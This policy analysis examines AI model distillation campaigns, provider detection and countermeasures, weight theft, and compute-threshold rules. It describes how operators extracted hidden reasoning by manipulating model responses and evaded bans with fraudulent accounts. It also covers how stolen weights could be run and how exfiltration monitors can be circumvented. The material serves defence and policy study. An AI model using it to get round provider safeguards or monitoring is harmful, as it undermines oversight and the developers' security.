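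OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's bar customers from training competing systems without permission, according to the Reuters report *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite* in The Straits Times. Reuters adds that distillation itself is not illegal. Enforcement has been selective. Academics and small open-model developers in America worried about these clauses in 2022 and 2023, but no provider had acted against any of the smaller developers by February 2026, according to Interconnects. Anthropic also doesn't sell Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so those buyers break its rules just by buying access.

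A hosted open model with a permissive licence, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, avoids most of these limits.

### The campaigns that providers have reported

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said the companies mostly wanted to copy Claude's skill at programming and using tools. It said DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a checklist and rewrite politically sensitive questions into forms that Chinese censors would accept.

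On 10 June Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren of the Senate Banking Committee. It alleged that operators linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts to carry out 28.8 million exchanges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026). The activity ran from 22 April to 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026).

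The September edition of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) raised the Alibaba figure to 151 million for May to July and added other companies. The table combines Anthropic's three disclosures, with daily averages where Anthropic gave dates.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, at least | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February | 150,000 | – |
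| Moonshot | Disclosed in February | 3.4 million | – |
| MiniMax | Disclosed in February | 13 million | – |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |

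The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their counts can't be added. The exchanges in the September report total about 190 million, nearly twelve times the February figure. Distillation may have grown that much, or Anthropic may have become better at finding it. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, warns that these are the provider's allegations and that nobody has independently verified them.

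A single trace can also take many exchanges. A mathematics problem takes one request, but an agent sends a new request at every turn, so 100,000 sessions of 60 turns would take 6 million requests. If MiniMax's 13 million exchanges were mostly agent turns, they would amount to perhaps 220,000 sessions of that length. Other requests generate no new training text. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges in ten days of June to Z.ai, most of which were used to clean reasoning that the company had already collected.

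OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from 30 September, describes a similar operation that began in early July and targeted its models' hidden reasoning. The operators obtained the reasoning by manipulating the model's responses, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or reaching its stored conversations. According to OKdiario, OpenAI in November attributed some of the attempts on its models to DeepSeek and to people linked to Moonshot.

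#### The advisory from three American agencies

The American government took up the accusations in September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

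Some of the dates in the advisory's evidence on DeepSeek don't fit. The agencies list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but Claude Sonnet 4 came out that May, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek could not have used any of these to train the original R1, and the last two came out after the period the agencies describe. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, so the list may mix the originals with later versions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old enough to have been teachers for the original R1, but the list doesn't show how much that model depended on American ones. The agencies' list for Moonshot oddly includes gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI gives away.

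The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. At $20 per million output tokens, a buyer would need 280 billion tokens, the output of more than 90 reference jobs, to spend another $5.6 million. A few billion tokens would have cost under $200,000, so the purchase price adds little to the total unless DeepSeek bought far more than that. The agencies may mean the cost of the research and human work that the data replaced, which is much harder to estimate.

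#### The Chinese response

None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. SCSP reports that Alibaba issued a denial, but of a separate allegation about supplying chips.

At meetings in Chengdu in July, American officials warned their Chinese counterparts that some collection of model outputs could amount to theft of intellectual property. According to an American official who spoke to Reuters, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against genuine theft, but made no concrete commitments. That month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against companies whose distillation amounted to theft. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that by September China was warning of countermeasures if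 America tried to constrain its AI models.

Chinese policy documents encourage distillation, particularly to make AI cheap enough for factories, but they don't instruct companies to use American models. One of Reuters' sources said some Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins.

### How providers notice

Accounts run by the same customer tend to have traits in common. Anthropic linked DeepSeek's accounts through identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, then used request metadata to trace them to particular researchers. Moonshot's request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly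 half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The prompts are a second source of evidence. A single request to act as an expert data analyst looks ordinary, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations on it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. It now uses classifiers to detect this kind of repetition and requests to write out hidden reasoning.

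Usage patterns also help providers notice distillation, especially on subscriptions. Subscribers pay a flat fee, so a distiller gains by using the subscription as heavily as possible. The three agencies advise providers to compare what each subscriber pays with what they use, and to watch for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage. An automated pipeline can also run day and night, which few individual subscribers do.

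None of these signs is proof, because a company that tests AI models or runs a customer-service product also sends many similar prompts around the clock. Providers therefore combine the evidence and try to attribute a whole group of accounts to one organisation before they act. Anthropic and OpenAI both share technical indicators with other providers, which helps with this.

#### What providers do about it

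Providers usually block the requests and ban the accounts. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week, and the pace rose sharply over the summer of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. Anthropic also asks suspicious users to verify their identity. Bans alone have limited effect because large operators can replace accounts. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another group.

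Providers can also make the output less useful by summarising the reasoning, which affects every customer. OpenAI tested whether automated attackers could recover the hidden reasoning from an earlier request, and their average success rate fell from 54% on GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, it fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. If the first pair of rates held for real requests, a distiller who wanted 300,000 hidden reasoning traces would have needed about 560,000 attempts on GPT-6 Astra and 150 million on GPT-6.2 Astra. But these are OpenAI's internal results, and human operators may find weaknesses that the automated attackers missed.

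The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers. This could damage a student model without its developer knowing why, though the agencies report that Chinese companies already check the quality of the answers they receive. Honest customers whom the provider wrongly suspected would also get worse answers.

Stronger safeguards on one model can push distillers to seek the same skills from another. Anthropic reports that Z.ai tried to collect Fable's cybersecurity skills and gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, which they thought had weaker safeguards.

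### Whether 300,000 exchanges would stand out

Spread over three months, the reference job comes to about 3,300 exchanges a day, and Alibaba's average between May and July was about 500 times higher. By volume alone, the reference job would probably look like any medium-sized customer. In its September report, Anthropic describes a dating-app company that used Claude to run fake personas. They wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, nearly eight times the number of traces in the reference job.

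Anthropic has nevertheless caught operations of this size. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were half as many as the reference job would need. Anthropic also found that Moonshot had sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. Neither the total nor the rate per account was remarkable. Anthropic noticed the DeepSeek operation through links between the accounts, and between the accounts and a known company.

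These cases don't show how often providers detect the buying of traces, because a provider can only report what it finds. A company that buys traces under its own name, in a country where the service is available, has no false accounts for the provider to link. The provider would see the company's requests but might have no reason to ask what it did with the answers. According to Reuters, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and trained an Alibaba model on 10,750 examples in two languages. They published the method in a paper in November 2024.

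A provider is more likely to notice a distiller who wants agent data than one who wants answers to mathematics problems. A set of 100,000 agent sessions would involve about 6 million requests, which is between the Moonshot and MiniMax totals from February. Repetitive prompts on one subject are also easier to recognise than varied ones.

### Conversations bought from someone else

A distiller can also obtain a closed model's outputs without sending it any prompts. Many users in countries where Claude is unavailable reach it through resellers, and some resellers save the conversations and sell them. Anthropic reports that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, trained on conversations bought from data vendors. The vendors got them from intermediaries between users and Claude, such as apps and routing services.

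The usual signs of distillation are weak here because real people wrote the prompts for their own purposes, so the requests are as varied as any other traffic. A provider may identify the reseller, but the sale happens off its platform, and banning the reseller doesn't recover what it has already sold. Martindale calls this route elusive, even if providers can stop more direct collection. After the sale, the remaining evidence may be whatever marks the teacher's text leaves in the student.

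Some companies seem to have become intermediaries themselves. Anthropic says that MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and infers that MiniMax did this to collect conversations for training. It also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude and saving the answers. By Anthropic's account, these customers believed they were using a Kimi or DeepSeek model, and the forwarded requests unknowingly gave an American company passwords, internal company documents and police data.

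Buying users' conversations saves a distiller the cost of running or renting a teacher, because the users have already paid for the answers. But the distiller can't choose the prompts. Most everyday requests are easier than the problems a distiller would select, and few come with a reference answer that a program could check against. The yield is probably low, and the buyer has to handle other people's private data.

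### The dispute over how much distillation helps

The three agencies describe distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' AI strategy. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

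Lambert took a middle position in Interconnects in February. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot had together taken 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is between 50 and 130 reference jobs, which he thought was enough to meaningfully improve a model's later training. The fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens, and he considered making it ten times larger very reasonable. But he expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model, and he doubted that distillation was crucial to the Chinese laboratories' capabilities.

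The volumes have grown since he wrote. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens, about ten times his estimate. He discounted DeepSeek's effort because it was small, but Anthropic has since reported 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks. If his assumption about tokens per exchange is roughly right for these campaigns, they are no longer small enough to discount for that reason.

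His other arguments don't depend on volume. One is that a stronger teacher can produce a worse student, as happened with GPT-5.3-Codex. The other is that in reinforcement learning, most of the computing power goes to generating the student's own attempts, which another model's outputs can't replace.

The timing of China's progress is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the agencies' claim. SCSP estimates from an Epoch AI chart that the gap between the best American and Chinese models was about 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025 and 9 points that November. Most of the narrowing therefore happened before or around the start of the campaigns that the agencies describe, and the gap widened during the following year. Unreported earlier distillation could have contributed to the narrowing, and the gap might have widened further without the later campaigns. SCSP cautions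 that one can't tell from the convergence how much of it came from Chinese engineering and how much from distillation. According to Just Security, the Brookings Institution suggests that large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese laboratories come close to American ones with far less compute.

Experiments would be better evidence than timelines. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation significantly improved programming, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also found that students gained dangerous skills in biology and cybersecurity from data that contained little about either subject. Its September report doesn't quantify these gains, so outsiders can't compare them with what the same student would have gained from an open teacher.

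Many of those involved also have something to gain from their position. Anthropic supports controls on chip exports to China and argues that distillation strengthens the case for them, since a company needs advanced chips to use the data at scale. The Frontier Model Forum likewise says that a student model's ability depends partly on the compute available to train it. Lambert thinks Anthropic overstates the threat but agrees with it about chips. He considers it almost impossible to stop distillation completely while companies sell access to their models, and expects limits on chip sales to have far more effect.

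## Running stolen weights

A provider can hide a model's reasoning, limit request rates and ban accounts, but none of these restrictions applies to someone running a stolen copy of the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists only two things the thief still needs, which are chips for inference and knowledge of the model's architecture, though the structure of the weights may reveal the architecture. The thief avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4.

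### What a thief has that a customer lacks

A distiller who steals the weights gains most from seeing the model's reasoning, which API customers pay for but mostly don't see. The thief also avoids the separate classifiers that pass some customers' requests to a weaker model. *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic's May 2025 account of its safeguards, gives as a reason to guard the weights that whoever obtains them could use the model without the protections around it.

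A thief can also see the probabilities that the model gives to every possible next token, the soft labels that API sellers don't expose. Stolen weights make on-policy distillation possible too. In this method the teacher corrects the student's own text, which takes more hardware time than generating a set of written traces.

A thief with the weights can also retrain the model, for example on their own documents or programming tools. Retraining a model with trillions of parameters takes far more memory and chips than running it, so many thieves who could run the model could not afford the hardware to retrain it.

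The API customer does have one advantage, because it can switch to each new model on release, as MiniMax did within 24 hours, while a stolen copy stays the same.

### Why distil a model one already holds

Distillers normally want traces because they can't get the teacher itself. A thief already has the teacher, and the student will probably be weaker, so the thief would need another reason to distill.

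One reason is the hardware needed to serve many people. DeepSeek's service generated 168 billion output tokens in one day in early 2025. By the scaling used later in this section, a model with 5 trillion parameters and the same share of them active as in DeepSeek-R1 would need about 10,000 H200s to generate that many in a day. A student the size of DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 13 billion active parameters, would need about 500. The student also fits on two H200s at 4 bits, so the thief could sell it to customers who run models on their own machines.

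For a small group of users, running the stolen model directly makes more sense than distilling it. An intelligence service that wants a hacking tool for a few hundred analysts could run the model on a few dozen chips, which would generate about 9,000 tokens per second. Distilling would take extra work and lose some of the ability that made the model worth stealing. The same applies to a criminal group with a few difficult tasks, if it can get the chips.

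The other reason is to hide where a product came from. If a stolen model is offered to the public, people can compare it with the original, and models with the same weights often make the same mistakes. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both missed a question about an obscure fact. The rate was 30% to 55% for versions of one model that share weights, while the median for models from different companies was zero.

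Distillation probably weakens this evidence but doesn't eliminate it. Li considers a match of 10% to 30% consistent with either further training of the same model or distillation from it. ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, matched four models from different developers on 36% to 50% of the shared errors, and Li suspects that Baidu trained it on a mixture of their outputs. Many of the comparisons use a few dozen questions or fewer, so they can raise suspicion but can't establish where a model came from.

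A company that already trains its own models has the strongest motive to distil. It could add traces from the stolen teacher to its next training run and sell the result under its own name. A thief with few users and no product whose origin it had to explain would use the stolen model directly.

### How large closed models might be

The memory a thief needs depends on the model's size, which closed developers do not publish. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* describes how outsiders estimate size from how fast a company serves a model and how much it charges. Li puts the error of such estimates at a factor of two or more, because they depend on the provider's chips, batch sizes and software.

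Li's own method estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it knows, since each fact takes up space in the parameters. It converts the score on a 1,400-question test into a parameter count, using a formula based on results from 93 open models of known size. A tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to the score, so a model that loses five points because it declines to answer more often looks half as large. This may be why the method estimates 236 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.8 and 892 billion for the older Opus 4.5. Li attributes the drop to refusals and does not think the models shrank.

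The table compares Li's estimates of model size with other published figures. Each of Li's estimates comes with a range that should contain the true size 90% of the time. Every figure is an outsider's estimate except the one for Grok 5.

| Model | Li's estimate | Li's range | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion | 9.7 trillion (Li's first version), 1.5 trillion (Benjamin and Lawrence) |
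| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 1.6 trillion | 0.5 to 5.1 trillion | 5.3 trillion (Li's first version), about 5 trillion (*The LLM Parameter Lie*) |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 2.1 trillion | 0.6 to 6.6 trillion | 2.7 trillion (*The LLM Parameter Lie*) |
| Grok 5 (xAI) | – | – | 6 trillion (announced by Elon Musk) |

The three estimates for GPT-5.5 come from mostly the same questions. Benjamin and Lawrence, who reran Li's first version, found that the code raised negative scores to zero, although the paper said it did not. This made small models look better and inflated the estimates for large ones. They also found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. They took the size of the change as a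 sign that the method was unreliable, and did not claim that 1.5 trillion was right. Li then changed the scoring and removed 89 questions, which produced the current estimate of 4.7 trillion.

The sizes of two models on Li's list are now known. The method estimates about 1.0 trillion parameters for GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion, and 1.4 trillion for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which has 1.02 trillion. Both estimates are about a third too high, well within Li's range.

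The other two sources are weaker. *The LLM Parameter Lie* (2026), a newsletter, presents its numbers for closed models as third-party approximations. The figure of 6 trillion parameters for Grok 5 in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* comes from Musk, who owns the company, but he gave it before the model's release. Scenarios of 2, 5 and 10 trillion parameters cover most of these figures. The smallest is below the size of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that anyone can download.

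### Chips for 2, 5 and 10 trillion parameters

At one byte per parameter, the weights alone fill 15, 36 or 71 H200s. The memory formula also includes room for the cache, and stored files are somewhat larger than the parameter count implies. The next table allows for both in the same way as the earlier table of open models, and rounds up to whole nodes of eight chips.

| Scenario | H200s, weights alone at 8 bits | H200s with working room, 8 bits | H200s with working room, 4 bits | B300s with working room, 8 bits |
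|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion | 15 | 24 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 trillion | 36 | 48 | 24 | 24 |
| 10 trillion | 71 | 88 | 48 | 48 |

Even the largest scenario needs only 11 nodes of H200s or six nodes of the newer B300s. Renting the 88 H200s costs about $180 an hour at retail prices. The nodes also need a fast network between them.

The job's duration is harder to estimate because it depends on the number of active parameters, which is also secret. In large open models, usually 3% to 6% of the parameters are active, with 3% in DeepSeek V4 Pro and 5.5% in R1. *The LLM Parameter Lie* gives an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 of 280 billion active parameters out of 1.76 trillion, or 16%. GPT-4 is an older design, so a share this high is less likely today.

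The following estimates start from NVIDIA's measurement of 1,436 output tokens per second per H200 for R1 and assume that speed falls in proportion to active parameters. They use the 8-bit machines from the previous table and a rent of $2.05 per chip-hour.

| Scenario | 3% active | 5.5% active | 16% active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion, 24 H200s | 940 chip-hours, 2 days, $1,900 | 1,730 chip-hours, 3 days, $3,500 | 5,000 chip-hours, 9 days, $10,300 |
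| 5 trillion, 48 H200s | 2,350 chip-hours, 2 days, $4,800 | 4,300 chip-hours, 4 days, $8,800 | 12,500 chip-hours, 11 days, $25,700 |
| 10 trillion, 88 H200s | 4,700 chip-hours, 2 days, $9,600 | 8,600 chip-hours, 4 days, $17,700 | 25,100 chip-hours, 12 days, $51,400 |

Chip-hours vary 27-fold, but the number of days depends almost entirely on the active share, because a larger model needs more chips to hold it and those chips also do the extra work. In every case the thief would finish the reference job within two weeks, so if a company took a month to discover the theft, the thief would already have the traces.

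In 2024, RAND put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, which would make the reference job cost less than $15,000. That limit is in the middle of the cost range for a 5-trillion-parameter model, although RAND's figure was for older models and chips.

The scaling could be wrong in either direction. With large batches, a chip spends much of its time reading weights and exchanging data with other chips, and neither necessarily grows in proportion to the active parameters. Designs also differ, and V4 Pro runs cheaply on the newest hardware despite having more active parameters than R1. Poor software would add the most time and cost. If the thief's software were as inefficient as the Open R1 project's, which was about 20 times slower per chip than NVIDIA's, the middle case would take 78 days on 48 H200s, and renting them would cost about $180,000. Buying the same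 number of tokens from Fable 5.2 costs $120,000, or perhaps half that at the batch price. A thief who can't run the model efficiently would save no money, but would still get the full reasoning.

### Software written for someone else's chips

An open model usually comes with instructions and published code, and the developers of vLLM and SGLang adapt their programs to it. Even with this help, a model can run slowly at first, as V4 Pro did on AMD chips. Nobody outside the company does this work for a closed model, so the thief's engineers would have to do it themselves.

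Running stolen weights is harder when the developer runs the model on chips it designed itself, as Google does with its TPUs. Programs tuned for those chips don't run on Nvidia hardware. The thief would have to write a new version that reproduces every step of the original calculation, and a small mistake could leave a model that runs but writes poor answers. If the developer already serves the model on Nvidia chips, the task is closer to adapting an open model.

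Without the developer's expertise, a thief who steals only the weights might get the model running, but slowly. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes the design knowledge behind AI systems as spread over source code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads, whereas the weights are a single digital object. A company can keep the weights on a few secured servers, but not what its engineers know, so the expertise is harder both to protect and to steal completely.

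The traces are useful for distillation only if the software is correct, but the software can be several times slower than the developer's and still finish the reference job within weeks.

### Catching the theft

The best time to notice the theft is while the weights are leaving the developer's systems. After that, detection depends on signs of the thief's private machine. RAND points out that frontier models take up terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. But developers can't simply disconnect the servers, because they have to keep their models online for customers.

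RAND's study drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, gives a total of 38 distinct kinds of attack. RAND sorts defences into five security levels according to the attackers they should stop.

| Level | Attackers that the system can probably stop |
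|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making an opportunistic attempt with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-level hackers in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable state-level hackers, even when the target is a top priority |

The security levels matter here because the groups best able to run a model of several trillion parameters are mostly states and large companies. SL3 defences would stop many thieves who would struggle to use the weights anyway, but might not stop those who could run them within days.

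#### Limits on outgoing data

In May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. Unusual traffic can also trigger a block. The company called the limits preliminary and hoped eventually to set them low enough that copying a whole model without detection would be very difficult. They were among more than 100 controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. The controls mainly target sophisticated non-state attackers, and Anthropic expected the first version to have flaws.

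A provider can't block its answers to customers, which are its main outgoing channel. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) considers an attacker who controls a server and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. The paper's defence recomputes answers on a separate, trusted machine and looks for differences that normal variation can't explain. Checking an answer is faster than generating it, because a finished answer needs only prefill.

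For a 1-terabyte model and a provider that sends out 1,000 GB of traffic per day, they estimate that the check would lengthen the theft from about one day to more than 200 days. At the same traffic, stealing a 5-terabyte model would take more than two and a half years. Open models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average, so after 200 days the thief could usually download an open model as good as the one being stolen, except in subjects such as research physics, where closed models keep a larger lead.

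The tests used open models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, much smaller than the models in any of the scenarios here, and the defence covers only this channel. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) conclude that such checks can limit the channel but can't close it, because a provider has to return answers.

#### What the companies say about their security

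AI companies rarely say which of RAND's levels they meet. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4, but stressed that no company had published this. In July 2026 RAND, also judging from outside, wrote that most frontier developers might already be taking the lower-level measures needed to protect their know-how.

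Work on SL5, the highest level, is at an early stage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, is a first attempt to turn the level into requirements for AI data centres. IFP, an American think tank, has published a proposal by RAND's authors for a national effort to reach SL5. They warn that AI models will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources, so defences that were adequate against criminals in 2024 may not stay adequate.

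### Whether anyone has stolen frontier weights

No company or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights. However, RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and possibly two, of models that ranked among the strongest of their day. It cited Meta's language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both became publicly available, so neither case resembles a secret theft by one company or state, and both models are far behind today's.

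American accusations against Chinese developers have mostly concerned distillation through purchased or fraudulent access. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (November 2026) found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. In *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story from around the start of October, Alper contrasts the many reports of distillation with the few known cases of stolen weights.

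The public record is a poor guide to how often weights are stolen, because a company might not notice a theft or might tell only the authorities. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI asking for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights. He argued that such a theft could wipe out America's lead in AI with a single click. None of the companies immediately commented.

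## Detecting a teacher that runs on private or rented chips

A distiller who runs the teacher on owned or rented chips has no API provider watching the account. A limit on computing power might catch the run instead, but only if several things are true:

1. Generating traces counts as training compute.
2. The amount is large enough to pass a threshold.
3. The machine is large enough that its owner has to register it.
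4. Someone checks what the machine is running.

A cap on training compute covers a teacher run only if the compute used to generate traces counts toward the cap and the total is high enough to exceed it. A rule on cluster size applies to any large enough cluster, whatever its chips are doing. Both need someone to check compliance, because an operator hiding a teacher run won't declare it.

### How the rules count generated data

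The EU has the most detailed rule. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer then has extra duties, such as evaluating the model and protecting it from attackers. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer that trains on synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible should include in that total the compute used to generate the data, including any data the developer discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 counts all 100. The reference job also counts traces before filtering.

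The wording doesn't limit this to compute on the developer's own machines, so the compute used to generate traces bought through an API would apparently count too. But the buyer of a closed model's output would have to guess how much compute that was, because the provider doesn't publish the model's size.

The Commission doesn't count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. The total for a student trained on the R1 traces that Hugging Face published therefore excludes the compute used to generate them. The compute that trained the teacher doesn't count either. But a developer who starts from existing weights should include the compute that produced them.

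The Commission also uses a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP to judge whether a model is general-purpose. Only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates counts toward this threshold, so the compute used to generate traces is excluded. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the duties apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, so they may never apply to a developer that keeps its student model private.

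California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The list does not include generating training data. The law also has a category for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Few distillers would be that large.

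The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lists data generation as one of the methods used to create frontier models, but its FLOP limits don't apply to writing traces.

Some researchers want a broader count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) describes a "distillation loophole", in which a developer reports the small amount spent on training a student and leaves out the large amount spent on training its teacher. It recommends counting everything the developer spent to produce the final model. This works better for a company that distils its own large model than for a distiller who downloads R1, because someone else paid for R1's training. The rule in *Keep the Future Human*, which adds the larger model's training compute to the student's, would give any student of R1 about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is above the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training,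 but below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The same rule would apply to a 1.5-billion-parameter student that a university class trained on public R1 traces, which few regulators would want to treat as a frontier model.

### The reference job beside the thresholds

Counting the traces would make little difference at this scale. The reference job on DeepSeek-R1 takes about 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the table shows how many such jobs it would take to reach each threshold.

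| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Does generated data count? | Reference jobs needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, frontier model | 10²⁶ | Not listed | 450,000 |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Yes, unless public | 45,000 |
| Scher and colleagues, ban on training | 10²⁴ | No | 4,500 |
| Scher and colleagues, ban on further training of existing models | 10²³ | No | 450 |
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | No | 450 |
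| Scher and colleagues, approval and monitoring | 10²² | No | 45 |

In the EU, the job would fall within the permitted error, because the Commission accepts compute estimates that are accurate to within 30%. For a model near 10²⁵ FLOP, that margin is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or more than 13,000 reference jobs.

Even the most demanding stolen model considered earlier, with 10 trillion parameters and 16% of them active, would use about 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, just under the lowest threshold in the table. Only much larger datasets would exceed it. The 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens implied by Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba would take between 1.1 and 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP on a teacher of R1's size.

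How compute is counted could matter more than the size of the teacher. The earlier count, which multiplied rated chip speed by time, gave 4.3 × 10²² FLOP at the slow Open R1 rate, four times the monitoring threshold of Scher and colleagues. The Commission's version of this method also multiplies by the chips' average utilisation, which lowers the figure. On an efficient machine, rated speed multiplied by time comes to about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, below every threshold.

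### Whether the machine is large enough to register

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, governments would put every "covered chip cluster" into a declared facility and monitor it. A cluster is covered if it exceeds 16 H100s in total speed (15,824 trillion operations per second) or total memory (1,280 GB). Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, have links of more than 25 gigabits per second between servers, or work together over a network.

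The memory test makes this the rule most likely to catch a teacher, since a teacher needs a lot of memory but little arithmetic. A node of eight B200s has 1,536 GB and a node of eight B300s has 2,304 GB, so the owner of either would have to declare it. A node of eight H200s has 1,128 GB and would not have to be declared, although it can run R1 at 8 bits. Sixteen H100s have exactly 1,280 GB. The definition covers clusters with "greater than" that amount, while the article on chips that may stay unmonitored covers sets of less than 16 H100-equivalents, so a set of exactly sixteen fits neither.

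Scher and colleagues chose the line with training in mind. By their estimate, 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small unregistered cluster is too slow for a banned training run. But the reference job takes only three days on eight H200s. They accept that the line might have to drop to 8 H100-equivalents, which would cover the H200 node because of its memory. Compressed teachers could still run on hardware below that line, and so could smaller ones such as gpt-oss-120b, which needs only one H100.

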